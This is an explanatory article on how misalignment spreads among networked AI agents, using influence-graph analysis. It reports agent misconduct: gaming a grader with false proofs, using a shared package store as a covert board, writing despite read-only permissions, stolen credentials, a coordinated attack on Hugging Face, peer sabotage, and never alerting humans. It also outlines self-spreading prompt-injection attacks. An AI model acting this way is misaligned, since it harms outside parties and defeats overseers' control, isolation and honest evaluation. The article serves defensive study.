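# How misalignment spreads across networks of AI agents, and what hubs do to the spread

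## Agents, networks and what it means for misalignment to spread

An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task over many steps and has tools, a memory and a way to send messages. A multi-agent system is a group of agents in which one agent's output can change what another does or knows. An agent is misaligned when it pursues aims or uses means that its instructions or operators forbid, and misalignment spreads when one agent's misbehaviour makes another agent's more likely. How far misalignment spreads depends partly on the models and partly on how the agents are connected. Researchers therefore borrow terms from network science and pay particular attention to hubs, the few agents or shared files with far more connections than the rest.

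Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) talked to companies for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, and found that few organisations connected agents on purpose. The exception was coding, where a lead agent splits a job among worker agents that run in parallel. But agents that serve different people in the same company may already interact without anyone planning it, through the documents, calendars and code they share.

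### What an agent reads

An agent runs in a loop in which a model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and plans again. A program called the harness turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and feeds the results back to the model. The model's context is all of its input at a given moment, which can include the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, web pages and files, messages from other agents, and its own earlier reasoning.

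The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent holds everything in a single context memory, whereas a conventional program has separate inputs for separate kinds of data. Labels in the agent's memory mark where one part stops and the next begins. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models do not track these labels reliably and judge where a passage came from largely by how it sounds. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, treats a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with its own powers that a less privileged party can persuade to use them.

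Developers defend agents by training models to give trusted instructions more weight, or by marking untrusted text so that it stands out. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), another survey, reports that such methods lower the risk without removing it. Reading untrusted text in a separate context is also effective, but the agent then has more trouble combining what it learns from different sources, which is often why people use an agent.

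### Why agents act on one another's output

Much of the influence between agents is designed. Often, one agent, the orchestrator, divides a job and sends the parts to subagents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, gives the orchestrator the role of an operator or user for its subagents, so they should treat its messages as instructions. The orchestrator should treat whatever they send back, including any commands, only as information. Claude should be courteous by default to agents outside this chain of command, but may treat them with suspicion if they turn adversarial. A connection between two agents may therefore carry authority in only one direction. This works only as well as the model can distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should treat only as information.

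An agent that receives a request from further up a chain of delegation tends to assume that somebody has approved it, and Reid and colleagues note that models generally aren't trained to question the authority of whoever prompts them. An agent without permission to do something can therefore ask an agent that has it, and the second agent may comply without any bad aim of its own.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested how well models notice an unreliable peer. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions about a situation it could not see, relying on reports from four scripted peers, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports partly overlapped, which made the lies detectable, but nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable. As the rate of lying increased, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet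 models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

More suspicion would not simply fix this, because an agent that discounts all its peers will also discount one that is right. In a companion experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while individual members held the decisive facts. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly close to 100 per cent of the time.

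### Nodes, links and four shapes

Each agent in a network is a node, and so is any store that several agents use, such as a file or database. A link is any channel through which one node can affect another. Reid and colleagues include among these channels structured calls between programs, messages in plain language, and reading and writing the same files. A node's degree is the number of links it has, and a hub is a node with a far higher degree than most others.

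Six agents, A to F, can be linked in several ways. In a star, also called hub-and-spoke, A is linked to each of the other five, which have no links among themselves. A is the hub, and B to F are the outer agents. In a chain, A is linked to B, B to C, and so on to F. A ring is a chain with F also linked to A. In a fully connected network, every agent is linked to every other.

| Shape | Links in total | Degree of each agent | Steps between the two most distant agents |
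|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 5 | 5 for the hub, 1 for the rest | 2 |
| Chain | 5 | 2, but 1 at the ends | 5 |
| Ring | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Fully connected | 15 | 5 | 1 |

The star and the chain have the same number of links but behave very differently. In the star, anything that starts at B reaches C only if the hub passes it on, and the hub can pass it to everyone at once. The hub is therefore the fastest distributor in the network and the natural place to put a check. In the fully connected network, every agent has as many links as the star's hub, but none is a hub because none has more links than the others.

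The direction of links also matters. An agent that reads from five others and writes to none can be influenced by all five but can't influence any other agent, so its number of links alone is a misleading measure of its influence.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a small number of underlying models may come to power a great many agents, which makes each such model a heavily connected node. This kind of hub does not appear on a diagram of the messages between agents. Agents built on the same model can fail in the same way without communicating. When Anthropic started 30 agents on one model at the same time to build a game, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Several agents misbehaving at once is therefore weak evidence that misalignment has spread between them.

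### Instructions, beliefs and ways of behaving

Three things can pass along a link. The simplest is an instruction, which is text that directs an agent to do something. It travels further if the agent passes it on. Hammond and colleagues observe that teams of agents that delegate to one another transmit information as well as instructions and goals, which can be corrupted by accident or by deliberate interference.

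A belief can spread between agents without an instruction attached. In mid-2025, agents from several companies were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a group chat and files. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a name that suggested an exported mailing list, without pointing out that there was no list. Every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed, so the file acted as a hub even though it was not an agent. According to Reid and colleagues, four agents searched for the list for four days while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist.

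The third thing is a behavior, such as skipping a check or ignoring a limit, that one agent copies after seeing another do it. The agent can copy it without being asked to and without believing anything false. In the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face hacking incident, one agent noted that the exploit was out of scope but carried on, giving "peers doing it" as one of its reasons, according to an investigation by the evaluation group METR quoted in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026). This is the hardest of the three to filter. A filter can remove an order from a message, and an outside source can correct a false claim, but an accurate account of what another agent did may contain neither.

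### Compromised, misaligned or mistaken

Suppose three agents each pay money into the wrong account. The first obeyed an order that an outsider had planted in an invoice. The second skipped an approval it knew it needed, to finish sooner. The third followed every rule but used an account number that another agent had got wrong. The loss is the same, but only the first agent is compromised, meaning that an outside party has taken over its behaviour. The first and second agents are both misaligned, because they did what their operators forbid, while the third is honestly mistaken.

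Großmann explains why such cases should not be sorted by their results. If people decide what an agent was supposed to do only after something has gone wrong, they can call almost any bad outcome misalignment, and the word no longer has a testable meaning. The target has to be fixed beforehand. Großmann doubts that anyone can do this for human values in general, but accepts that it is possible for a narrow target, such as a list of approved actions. A company can use written permissions and approval rules as the target for its own agents.

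The distinction matters when reading the research because much of it tracks errors and opinions rather than forbidden acts. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), errors planted at the centre of a star network spread to far more of the system than errors planted at an outer agent. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. Over five rounds of communication, hallucinations from central agents spread faster and further, while those from agents at the edge often failed to spread. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), agents played a game of settling on a shared name, and the most efficient way to overturn a convention was to place ordinary but stubborn agents at the hubs.

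These results are good evidence of how widely a hub's messages spread, because messages that enter every other agent's context do so whether they contain a wrong date or a harmful order. They are poor evidence of how many agents would follow the harmful order. Developers train models to refuse harmful acts, but a plausible wrong date does not trigger a refusal, so the share of agents that accept a false fact is probably higher than the share that would do something forbidden. These experiments alone cannot show how much higher. An important exception is a false claim of permission, such as "The operator has approved this." An agent that accepts this claim may do something forbidden in good faith.

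Even for beliefs, the evidence is divided on whether network shape matters. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight models shifted their confidence in a claim over 73,080 controlled exchanges, then simulated populations of 10,000 agents that updated the same way. A standard measure of how tightly connected a network is explained almost none of the differences in outcome, and populations of several models drifted into confident agreement on false claims whatever the structure. This conflicts with the hub studies less than it seems to, because they placed something at a chosen point in the network and found that the choice of point mattered. In Dhayalkar's populations, the exchanges themselves introduce small errors, so there is no single source to contain.

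### Why testing agents one at a time may miss the problem

Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that, to the best of their knowledge, security testing of the leading models covered only individual systems. They objected that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally. To illustrate this, they had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and after each rewrite checked whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6 per cent each time, which a test of a single rewrite might well miss. The model and the exact figures are long out of date, but small losses compound in the same way along any chain.

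Harm can also come from combining models. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Jones and others, who paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that does not, and divided a task between them. Single models produced the vulnerable code the researchers requested in less than 3 per cent of attempts, while one pair produced it in 43 per cent.

More recent experiments show that agents can come into conflict even when each one's task is harmless. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to port the same program, each to a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. Copies of every model tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging one another by disabling accounts and killing processes. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6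 ended by force or never settled. Testing one agent on one migration would not have revealed this conflict.

Single-agent tests are still useful. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a three-agent pipeline in which a flawed first plan was the strongest predictor of failure and later agents corrected few of the earlier errors. A first agent that plans better therefore leaves fewer errors to spread. They advise testing the assembled system as well, in a sandbox and over many rounds, because failures that arise from interaction take time to appear.

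Anyone assessing a particular network can take the questions in this order, since the later answers depend on the earlier ones:

1. Which agents can influence which others, and through what messages, files and tools?
2. How does a harmful instruction get from one agent to the next?
3. Can agents pick up misbehaviour from their peers when there is no attacker?
4. Once misbehaviour has started, will it grow or die out?
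5. How much more damage does a compromised hub do than a compromised outer agent?
6. How far has the behaviour of the network as a whole moved from what its operators expect?
7. What limits the spread, and how can the operators check that the limits work?

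## Mapping who can influence whom, and what two incidents show

An assessor draws an influence graph to show which agents can influence which others. Most organisations that run several agents already have a diagram of how the agents should work together. The influence graph is usually larger because it also has to cover whatever else the agents could do with the access they have.

### Drawing the graph

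The assessor first lists the agents, including any that belong to other teams or serve other users. The assessor then lists the channels and adds a node for every store that at least two agents can open.

| Channel | Who influences whom | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The sender influences the receiver | Message logs |
| Delegated tasks | The orchestrator influences the subagent, whose result influences the orchestrator | The orchestrator's settings |
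| Shared memory | Whoever writes an entry influences whoever later retrieves it | The memory's access list |
| Files, calendars and code | Whoever can edit influences whoever opens | Sharing permissions |
| Package stores and caches | Whoever can add an entry influences whoever lists or installs it | The account that the agents use for the service |
| Tool output | Whoever can change what a tool returns influences whoever calls it | The data behind the tool |

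Agents' permissions are a better guide to who can influence whom than the intended purposes of the services they use, because agents have communicated through services that nobody set up for it. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) recounts that in June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. Their task allowed them to read the internet but not write to it, yet they found a way to write and used the wiki to pool answers. A store can also link agents that never run at the same time. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case from Britain's AI Security Institute in which instances of Claude Mythos 5 coordinated across evaluation runs through public code repositories.

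Every link then needs an arrow that points the way influence travels, from the node that writes to the node that reads. An agent that only reads a file gets an arrow from the file, and an agent that can also edit it gets a second arrow towards the file. Studies of online networks often draw the arrows in reverse. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), an analysis of a social platform for agents, draws an arrow from the commenter to the author of the post, although any influence ran the other way. Anyone who borrows such a graph has to reverse its arrows first, or the most influenced agents will look like the most influential.

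A link also has a trust weight, which is how much the writer's output influences the reader's views and actions. If there are logs, the assessor can sample the times an agent read something through the link and count how often it then changed what it was doing. Without logs, the assessor can assign rough grades, for example by grading an orchestrator's instructions to a subagent higher than the results the subagent sends back. The number of messages is a poor substitute for the weight, because a single message may redirect an agent for the rest of its run while many messages on a busy link may change nothing.

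Once the arrows are drawn, the assessor can look for hubs. The simplest measure is degree, with incoming and outgoing links counted separately. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* divides each count by the number of other nodes, so a node with an outgoing link to every other node has an out-degree score of 1. In an influence graph, a node with a high out-degree can influence many others, and a node with a high in-degree can be influenced by many others.

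The second measure, betweenness, is based on how often a node lies on the shortest routes between other agents. For every pair of agents s and t, the assessor finds the shortest routes from s to t that follow the arrows. The betweenness of node v is the sum of σ(s,t|v) / σ(s,t) over all pairs, where σ(s,t) is the number of these routes and σ(s,t|v) is the number that pass through v. A node on the only shortest route between two agents scores 1 for that pair, and a node on one of two shortest routes scores a half. Betweenness identifies go-betweens, which may have few links but join groups that have no other connection. Using it means assuming that influence takes the shortest route. This simple form also ignores weights, so links with almost no weight should be dropped before counting.

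Finally, the assessor starts from each agent that reads text from outside the organisation, such as emails or web pages, and follows the arrows to find every node the text could eventually affect.

### A shared file that nobody drew

Suppose a company runs six agents in two systems. In one, a planner hands tasks to a researcher, a coder and a tester, which send back their results. In the other, a support agent answers customers' emails and asks a finance agent to pay refunds, and the finance agent reports back. The design diagram has eight arrows, and none of them joins the two systems. From the diagram, it looks like the planner is the only hub and a harmful instruction in a customer's email could spread no further than the finance agent.

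But all six agents start each task by reading a file of company notes. The researcher can also write to the file to record findings, and the support agent can write to it to record complaints. This adds eight more arrows, six from the file to its readers and two from its writers to the file.

| Node | Arrows in | Arrows out | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| Planner | 4 | 3 | 9 |
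| Researcher | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Support agent | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Finance agent | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Coder | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tester | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Six agents make 30 pairs if we count A to B and B to A separately. In the design diagram, only 14 of those pairs had a route. With the file included, all 30 do, and the customer's email can get from the support agent to the coder through the file alone.

The file has eight links and the planner has seven, but the file's betweenness is much higher because every route between the two systems runs through it. If the company stopped the support agent from writing to the file, the file and the planner would have seven links each, but nothing a customer wrote could reach the planner's team. The number of links alone would therefore be a bad basis for deciding what to change.

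### The package store that became a message board

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, so a design diagram would have shown no links between them. But the agents installed software from a shared package store, an internal copy of Artifactory, which does not keep its users' activity separate, so an agent could see what others were fetching. Permission to install packages also allowed an agent to create folders, and a folder's name could hold a message.

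In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened next at OpenAI over six days. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. On July 8 an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most seem to have been trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

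The influence graph of these agents is close to a star, with the store at its centre and every agent able to read from it and write to it. The store had been a hub for some time. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the first request for help to May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note asking others to upload a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. In late June, staff investigating a security alert noticed that agents were using the store as an improvised message board, but nobody mapped the link, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered.

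After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the store, erasing the messages, and removed the agents' shared login. The tests resumed on July 7, and by the following afternoon agents were leaving messages again in a new form. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of them while the earlier board existed, which probably made the model more likely to think of leaving messages. The store also outlasted the agents that used it, and on July 19, agents running on a different model used material that earlier agents had left there to regain administrator access.

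Besides using the store, agents passed files through outside services and other parts of Artifactory. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication within the store. Wijk and colleagues think channels outside the store carried a small minority of all unauthorised communication.

### How quickly agents joined the attack

On July 10 one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read data from a Hugging Face server, and a second agent reproduced the method and posted it for everyone. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. The last figure is a share of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them took part only briefly.

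The agents on the board were far from a random sample, so the figure of 90 per cent doesn't show that exposure to the board was almost enough to make an agent join. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. Agents generally came across the board while looking for a way round a task they could not do. Anderson points out that they were already somewhat misaligned by then, and may have been easier to influence because the board helped to justify what they were doing. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents that OpenAI launched.

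The agents' reasons for joining also suggest that they had much in common before they met. Wijk and colleagues used an AI model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications closely. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they learned from the board of an opportunity that suited an aim they already had.

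The board still played a large part in the attack. Few of these agents would have found both the credentials and the way in by themselves, but everyone had both within hours through the board. Agents there also came to feel a strong sense of obligation to one another. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs because others on the board asked them to and argued that the results would help hundreds. In an influence graph, the links between these agents had a very high trust weight, even though the agents had never met before and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

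Wijk and colleagues estimated something very like a trust weight. For each important message an agent read, an AI model scored from 1 to 5 how much the agent then changed what it was doing. On the afternoon of July 11, about 60 per cent of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack, but among high-scoring messages the share was about 90 per cent. Counting messages alone would have underestimated how far the attack had taken over.

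The transcripts also sometimes made it possible to tell copying from coincidence. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody wrote to it. Five hours later, another agent set one up, apparently without knowing about the first. About eight hours after that, a third mailbox appeared, and within minutes another agent looked at it and decided to do the same. Without a record of that agent's reasoning, this would have looked like another independent invention.

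### Coordinators on the board

Some agents on the board became hubs themselves. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a successor about ten hours later, because the successor had the same task and a much larger budget. The successor then divided the work of hundreds of agents into projects. During its active periods, it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from close to 20 per cent on July 9 to about 5 per cent by July 11, as other coordinators became busier.

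The coordinator's reach was wider than that suggests, because agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues checked 30 agents chosen at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. With a sample of 30, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half. An out-degree score would miss this indirect reach because it counts only direct links.

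The same coordinator sent some assignments connected with the attack on Hugging Face but was not one of its leaders. Other agents took the lead within hours, including the one that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers. Coordinators replaced one another fairly easily as long as they could pass on what they knew through the board.

Then, at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment. They included all eleven that the analysis had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity fell sharply, as one would expect if the attack had depended on them. But many ordinary agents stopped too, and the attack had not turned up anything useful about the scorer, so the remaining agents had less reason to continue. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the runs ended, though they suspect an outside process killed them. The episode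 therefore cannot show how much the coordinators mattered. Experiments that compromise one hub at a time provide better evidence.

A shared store also makes it hard to know who is influencing whom, because an arrow from an agent to the store is only as reliable as the store's record of who wrote what. Anyone could post on the board under any name, and on July 13 one agent accidentally posted under another's and set off an action it had not intended. Agents responded by cryptographically signing important messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

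### Agents that refused, and the limits of the inquiry

A few agents held back. One came across another agent's datasets on Hugging Face, recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another had a key that would have let it delete or reboot Hugging Face's machines but chose not to on ethical grounds, though it went on using stolen credentials. A third asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, then dropped the idea when a peer objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access. Restraint could therefore spread through the board as well as misbehaviour, but Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

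No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that briefly considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to do it. A few took their concerns to the board instead, as though it had the authority to deal with them.

The inquiry's main weakness for estimating spread is that it has no comparison group. OpenAI selected almost all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts because the agents had used the board or shown signs of the intrusion. The transcripts can show what agents did after finding the board, but not how many similar agents would have attacked something without it. Coverage of the board itself is good. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 of them to the exact actions that wrote them, and they believe they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity there.

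They also depended heavily on AI agents to read the material, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. The counts of agents and messages are probably sound, but the classifications of motives and the rankings of coordinators deserve less confidence.

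The rates also do not carry over to ordinary deployments. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents, and the tests ran without the safeguards OpenAI gives its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software cut the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than one per cent of its former level. The structural finding does carry over, because many organisations have a package store and few would think to include it on a map of how their agents communicate.

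### False proofs in a shared library

Google DeepMind's researchers built their shared store on purpose. Davide Paglieri and five colleagues described the experiment in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, which came out on September 3, 2026, according to tbreak. They gave 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in a language that a computer can check. The agents could post on a public board, send one another private messages and read a shared library, to which the system added every proof the automatic grader accepted. The researchers told every agent that proofs had to be genuine and that attempts to get round the check would earn no credit.

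The agents had proved 37 of the conjectures honestly when one of them found a flaw in the grader that let it pass off false proofs as real ones. Over the next 27 minutes, agents used the flaw to "solve" the remaining 34. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the exploit spread mostly through the library. Agents looking for good techniques opened the false proofs, worked out the method and saved it in their own notes. Agents later spread it further through private messages.

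On an influence graph, each agent has an arrow to the grader, the grader has an arrow to the library, and the library has an arrow to all 100 agents. The grader is the only check on this route, so a single flaw in it opened a path from any agent to every other. The false proofs were also more credible than ordinary messages would have been, because they had passed the official test. Their presence in the library was evidence that the threat of punishment was empty, and one agent that had at first refused to cheat wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff".

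The 27 minutes measure how fast the problems ran out, not how fast the agents changed. Paglieri and colleagues found that 9 per cent of the agents exploited the flaw without much hesitation, 5 per cent hesitated or refused at first and then joined in, and 24 per cent refused and objected. The other 62 per cent never noticed. All 100 agents had access to the library, but most were too busy with real proofs to look at the false ones before the problems ran out. An influence graph shows which agents could be exposed, and the number actually exposed may be much smaller.

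Agents that never noticed the cheating still lost the problems they were working on, because each conjecture closed as soon as one agent had an accepted proof. This also put pressure on the honest agents that did notice. The longer they kept to the rules, the fewer problems remained, and some of those that started cheating late gave that as their reason. With the same flaw but no race, cheating might have spread more slowly.

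The objectors used the same channels as the cheats. One checked the library, told three peers that the proofs were fake and announced that it would stop work until somebody restored the integrity of the process. Another confirmed the flaw in its own test, declined to use it, warned everyone on the public board and then quit. Several filed reports that proposed repairs, but Clark notes that nobody was reading those reports during the run. The agents also could not dispute a proof or remove it from the library, so the false proofs stayed where every agent would look for examples. The warnings were scattered across private messages and a message board.

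Paglieri and colleagues conclude that open channels let agents police one another, and they contrast their agents with groups that coordinated through hidden channels and showed little dissent. Openness clearly helped the objectors see what was going on, but it may not explain why there were so many. DeepMind's group included all 100 agents in the experiment, whereas OpenAI's board attracted agents that were already trying to get round their task, so it would have had fewer objectors in any case. The models and instructions also differed.

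According to tbreak, the same split between cheats, converts and objectors appeared again in independent runs. But all 100 agents had the same underlying model, and some could have found the flaw without help. A run without the library would show how many agents find it on their own, and controlled experiments on copied cheating include this kind of comparison.

### Who replies to whom on Moltbook

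Both incidents took place on one company's systems. Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents post, shows how agents belonging to many different people are linked. For *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) collected the posts and comments from the site's first three and a half days, in late January 2026, and drew an arrow from each agent to every agent it replied to. The resulting graph had 5,981 agents and 70,145 arrows, about 0.2 per cent of the possible arrows.

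The graph resembles several stars joined together. Network scientists measure this with assortativity, the correlation between the numbers of links that two connected nodes have. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that nodes with many links mostly connect to nodes with few. Holtz found −0.210, and *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) also reports a negative value. Only about 20 per cent of links went both ways, meaning that each agent had replied to the other at some point, compared with 30 to 70 per cent in some human networks.

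The arrows in these studies point from the replier to the author, but influence runs from the author to the replier, so reversing the arrows to follow influence changes which agents count as hubs. The typical agent had received replies from six others but had replied to only one, and a small number of very active agents wrote a disproportionate share of the replies. Those active agents have the most outgoing arrows in Holtz's graph because they responded to the most posts, which makes them the agents with the greatest known exposure to others. The agents with the widest influence are the ones that attracted the most replies.

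Two agents in the main part of the graph were 2.91 steps apart on average, but Holtz ignored the direction of the arrows when measuring these distances, so a harmful message could not follow some of the short routes. Conversations hardly ever went beyond one step, since 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply. On this evidence, a popular post on Moltbook could reach many agents at once, but few of them would visibly pass it on.

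Replies are also an incomplete record of influence. An agent can read a post into its context without replying, and the data won't show it. More than two thirds of all posts went to a single community called "general", and any agent that browsed it was reading from a shared store. This community may well have been the largest hub on the site. Holtz's graph includes only agents as nodes, so it omits the community, just as the company's diagram omitted the notes file.

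Repetition is not good evidence of spread either. Exact duplicates made up 34.1 per cent of messages, and seven texts, several of them cryptocurrency advertisements, accounted for 16.1 per cent. The agents may have copied these from one another, or a few owners may have told many agents to post the same thing. Only copying would show that one agent had influenced another, and a count of duplicates cannot distinguish the two.

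The figures also depend on when and how researchers collect the data. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026), a later study, reports an average of 4.164 links per agent, with about 1.1 per cent of possible links present and an average distance of 3.44 steps. A network with those figures would have only about 380 agents, far fewer than Holtz studied. The proportion of possible links present usually falls as a network grows, so the higher proportion in the later study does not mean that agents on Moltbook had become more closely connected.

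## How harmful instructions pass from one agent to the next

An arrow on an influence graph means that text can pass from one agent to another, but a harmful instruction may be lost along the way. For example, at the company whose notes file connects the support agent to the coder, a customer's email might contain an instruction to copy private records to an outside address.

### What has to happen at each link

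For the instruction to take effect at an agent and then move on, four things have to happen:

1. The text enters the agent's context.
2. The agent takes it as something to do, and not just as information about what somebody wrote.
3. The agent acts on it, for which it needs the right tools and permissions.
4. The agent puts the instruction into a message or file that another agent will read.

The third step can fail without stopping the fourth. The support agent may be unable to open the records but still copy the instruction into the notes file, and the coder may have the access that the support agent lacks. An attack that starts at an agent with few permissions can therefore still be dangerous.

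Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how often agents take planted text as an instruction. They built a six-agent system for analysing financial documents and attacked it in 14 ways, with 50 texts for each. Agents overstepped their roles in 43 per cent of attempts when the instructions were hidden in a tool's output, 31 per cent when they were in messages between agents, and 19 per cent when they were in the user's own input. These figures are closer to a worst case than an average, because Paul and Nandy reworked the texts that failed in early rounds and reported the highest rate among three models, all of which are now old.

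The fourth step often fails if the attacker has not planned for it. *Tipping the Dominos* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested two existing attacks on three multi-agent systems. The attacks had worked on single agents in 37 to 77 per cent of attempts, but in the multi-agent systems neither ever led to a harmful action such as deleting a file. In one system, the agent that browsed the web took in the harmful instruction, but it never reached the agent that managed files.

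### The first attacks that spread by themselves

An attacker can get around this problem with an instruction that makes each agent pass it on. An early demonstration, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), used an image. It simulated up to one million agents running on LLaVA-1.5, an early open model that can read pictures. In each round the agents paired off at random, and one agent in each pair picked a picture from its album and asked the other about it. The researchers placed a single altered picture in one agent's album. An agent that had this picture was very likely to pick it, and the picture led both agents to produce harmful text. After 27 to 31 rounds, almost every agent had the picture and was behaving harmfully.

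Gu and colleagues also worked out when such an attack would die out. Only the agent asking the question could pass the picture on, so a carrier could do so in about half of its rounds. Let β be the chance that the picture passes to a clean partner, and γ the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round. While carriers are rare, each creates about β/2 new ones per round, so the attack dies out if β is at most 2γ.

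In *Agent Smith*, the software saved every picture in the partner's album, so the agents did not have to be persuaded to copy anything. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) tested text that the agents had to repeat themselves. It sent harmful instructions down a line of agents and compared a version that told each agent to pass on the whole text with a version that did not. When agents saw only part of the earlier conversation, the version without the copying order seldom got past the second agent. The self-replicating version got further, but it succeeded about 20 per cent less often than it did when all the agents shared a full history. One agent that doesn't comply breaks the chain unless the next agent can read the instruction in a shared history.

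Having to copy the instructions also made the attack harder to carry out. Data theft needs several agents to do different things in the right sequence, and in longer lines of agents with a shared history, it worked slightly better when the agents weren't told to copy the instructions. An attack's success also depended on the model's competence. Attacks on GPT-4o usually failed because the model ignored them, while those on GPT-3.5 more often failed because it did the task badly. Once GPT-4o was compromised, it carried out the attack more reliably.

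Lee and Tiwari then put 10 to 50 agents in a simulated town, where they chatted in pairs and could recall only three memories at a time. If the harmful text ranked as important in an agent's memory, it reached all 50 agents in about 11 turns. Otherwise, the number of compromised agents soon fell to zero, because an instruction that an agent stores but doesn't retrieve never gets back into its context.

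### Why agents obey other agents

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether the source of an instruction changes how a model responds. They told 18 models to install malware, giving each the same command from three sources. Seventeen models ran it when it came in the user's prompt, and 15 when it came in a retrieved document. All 18 ran it when another agent asked them to, including those that had refused it from a user or a document.

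The attack exploits the trust between agents. An agent might treat an order in a document from an unknown source as suspicious. But if another agent reads the document and passes the order on, it arrives as a request from a peer. Lupinacci and colleagues think models treat their peers as trustworthy by default, which bypasses safety training designed for dealing with people.

Paul and Nandy's attacks worked less often through messages between agents than through tools. Lupinacci and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, but they counted the models that could be compromised, while Paul and Nandy counted successful attempts. A model may obey one harmful request from a peer and still refuse most of them. Together, the results suggest that nearly every model of that period had this weakness, but they don't show that messages from peers are always the easiest route.

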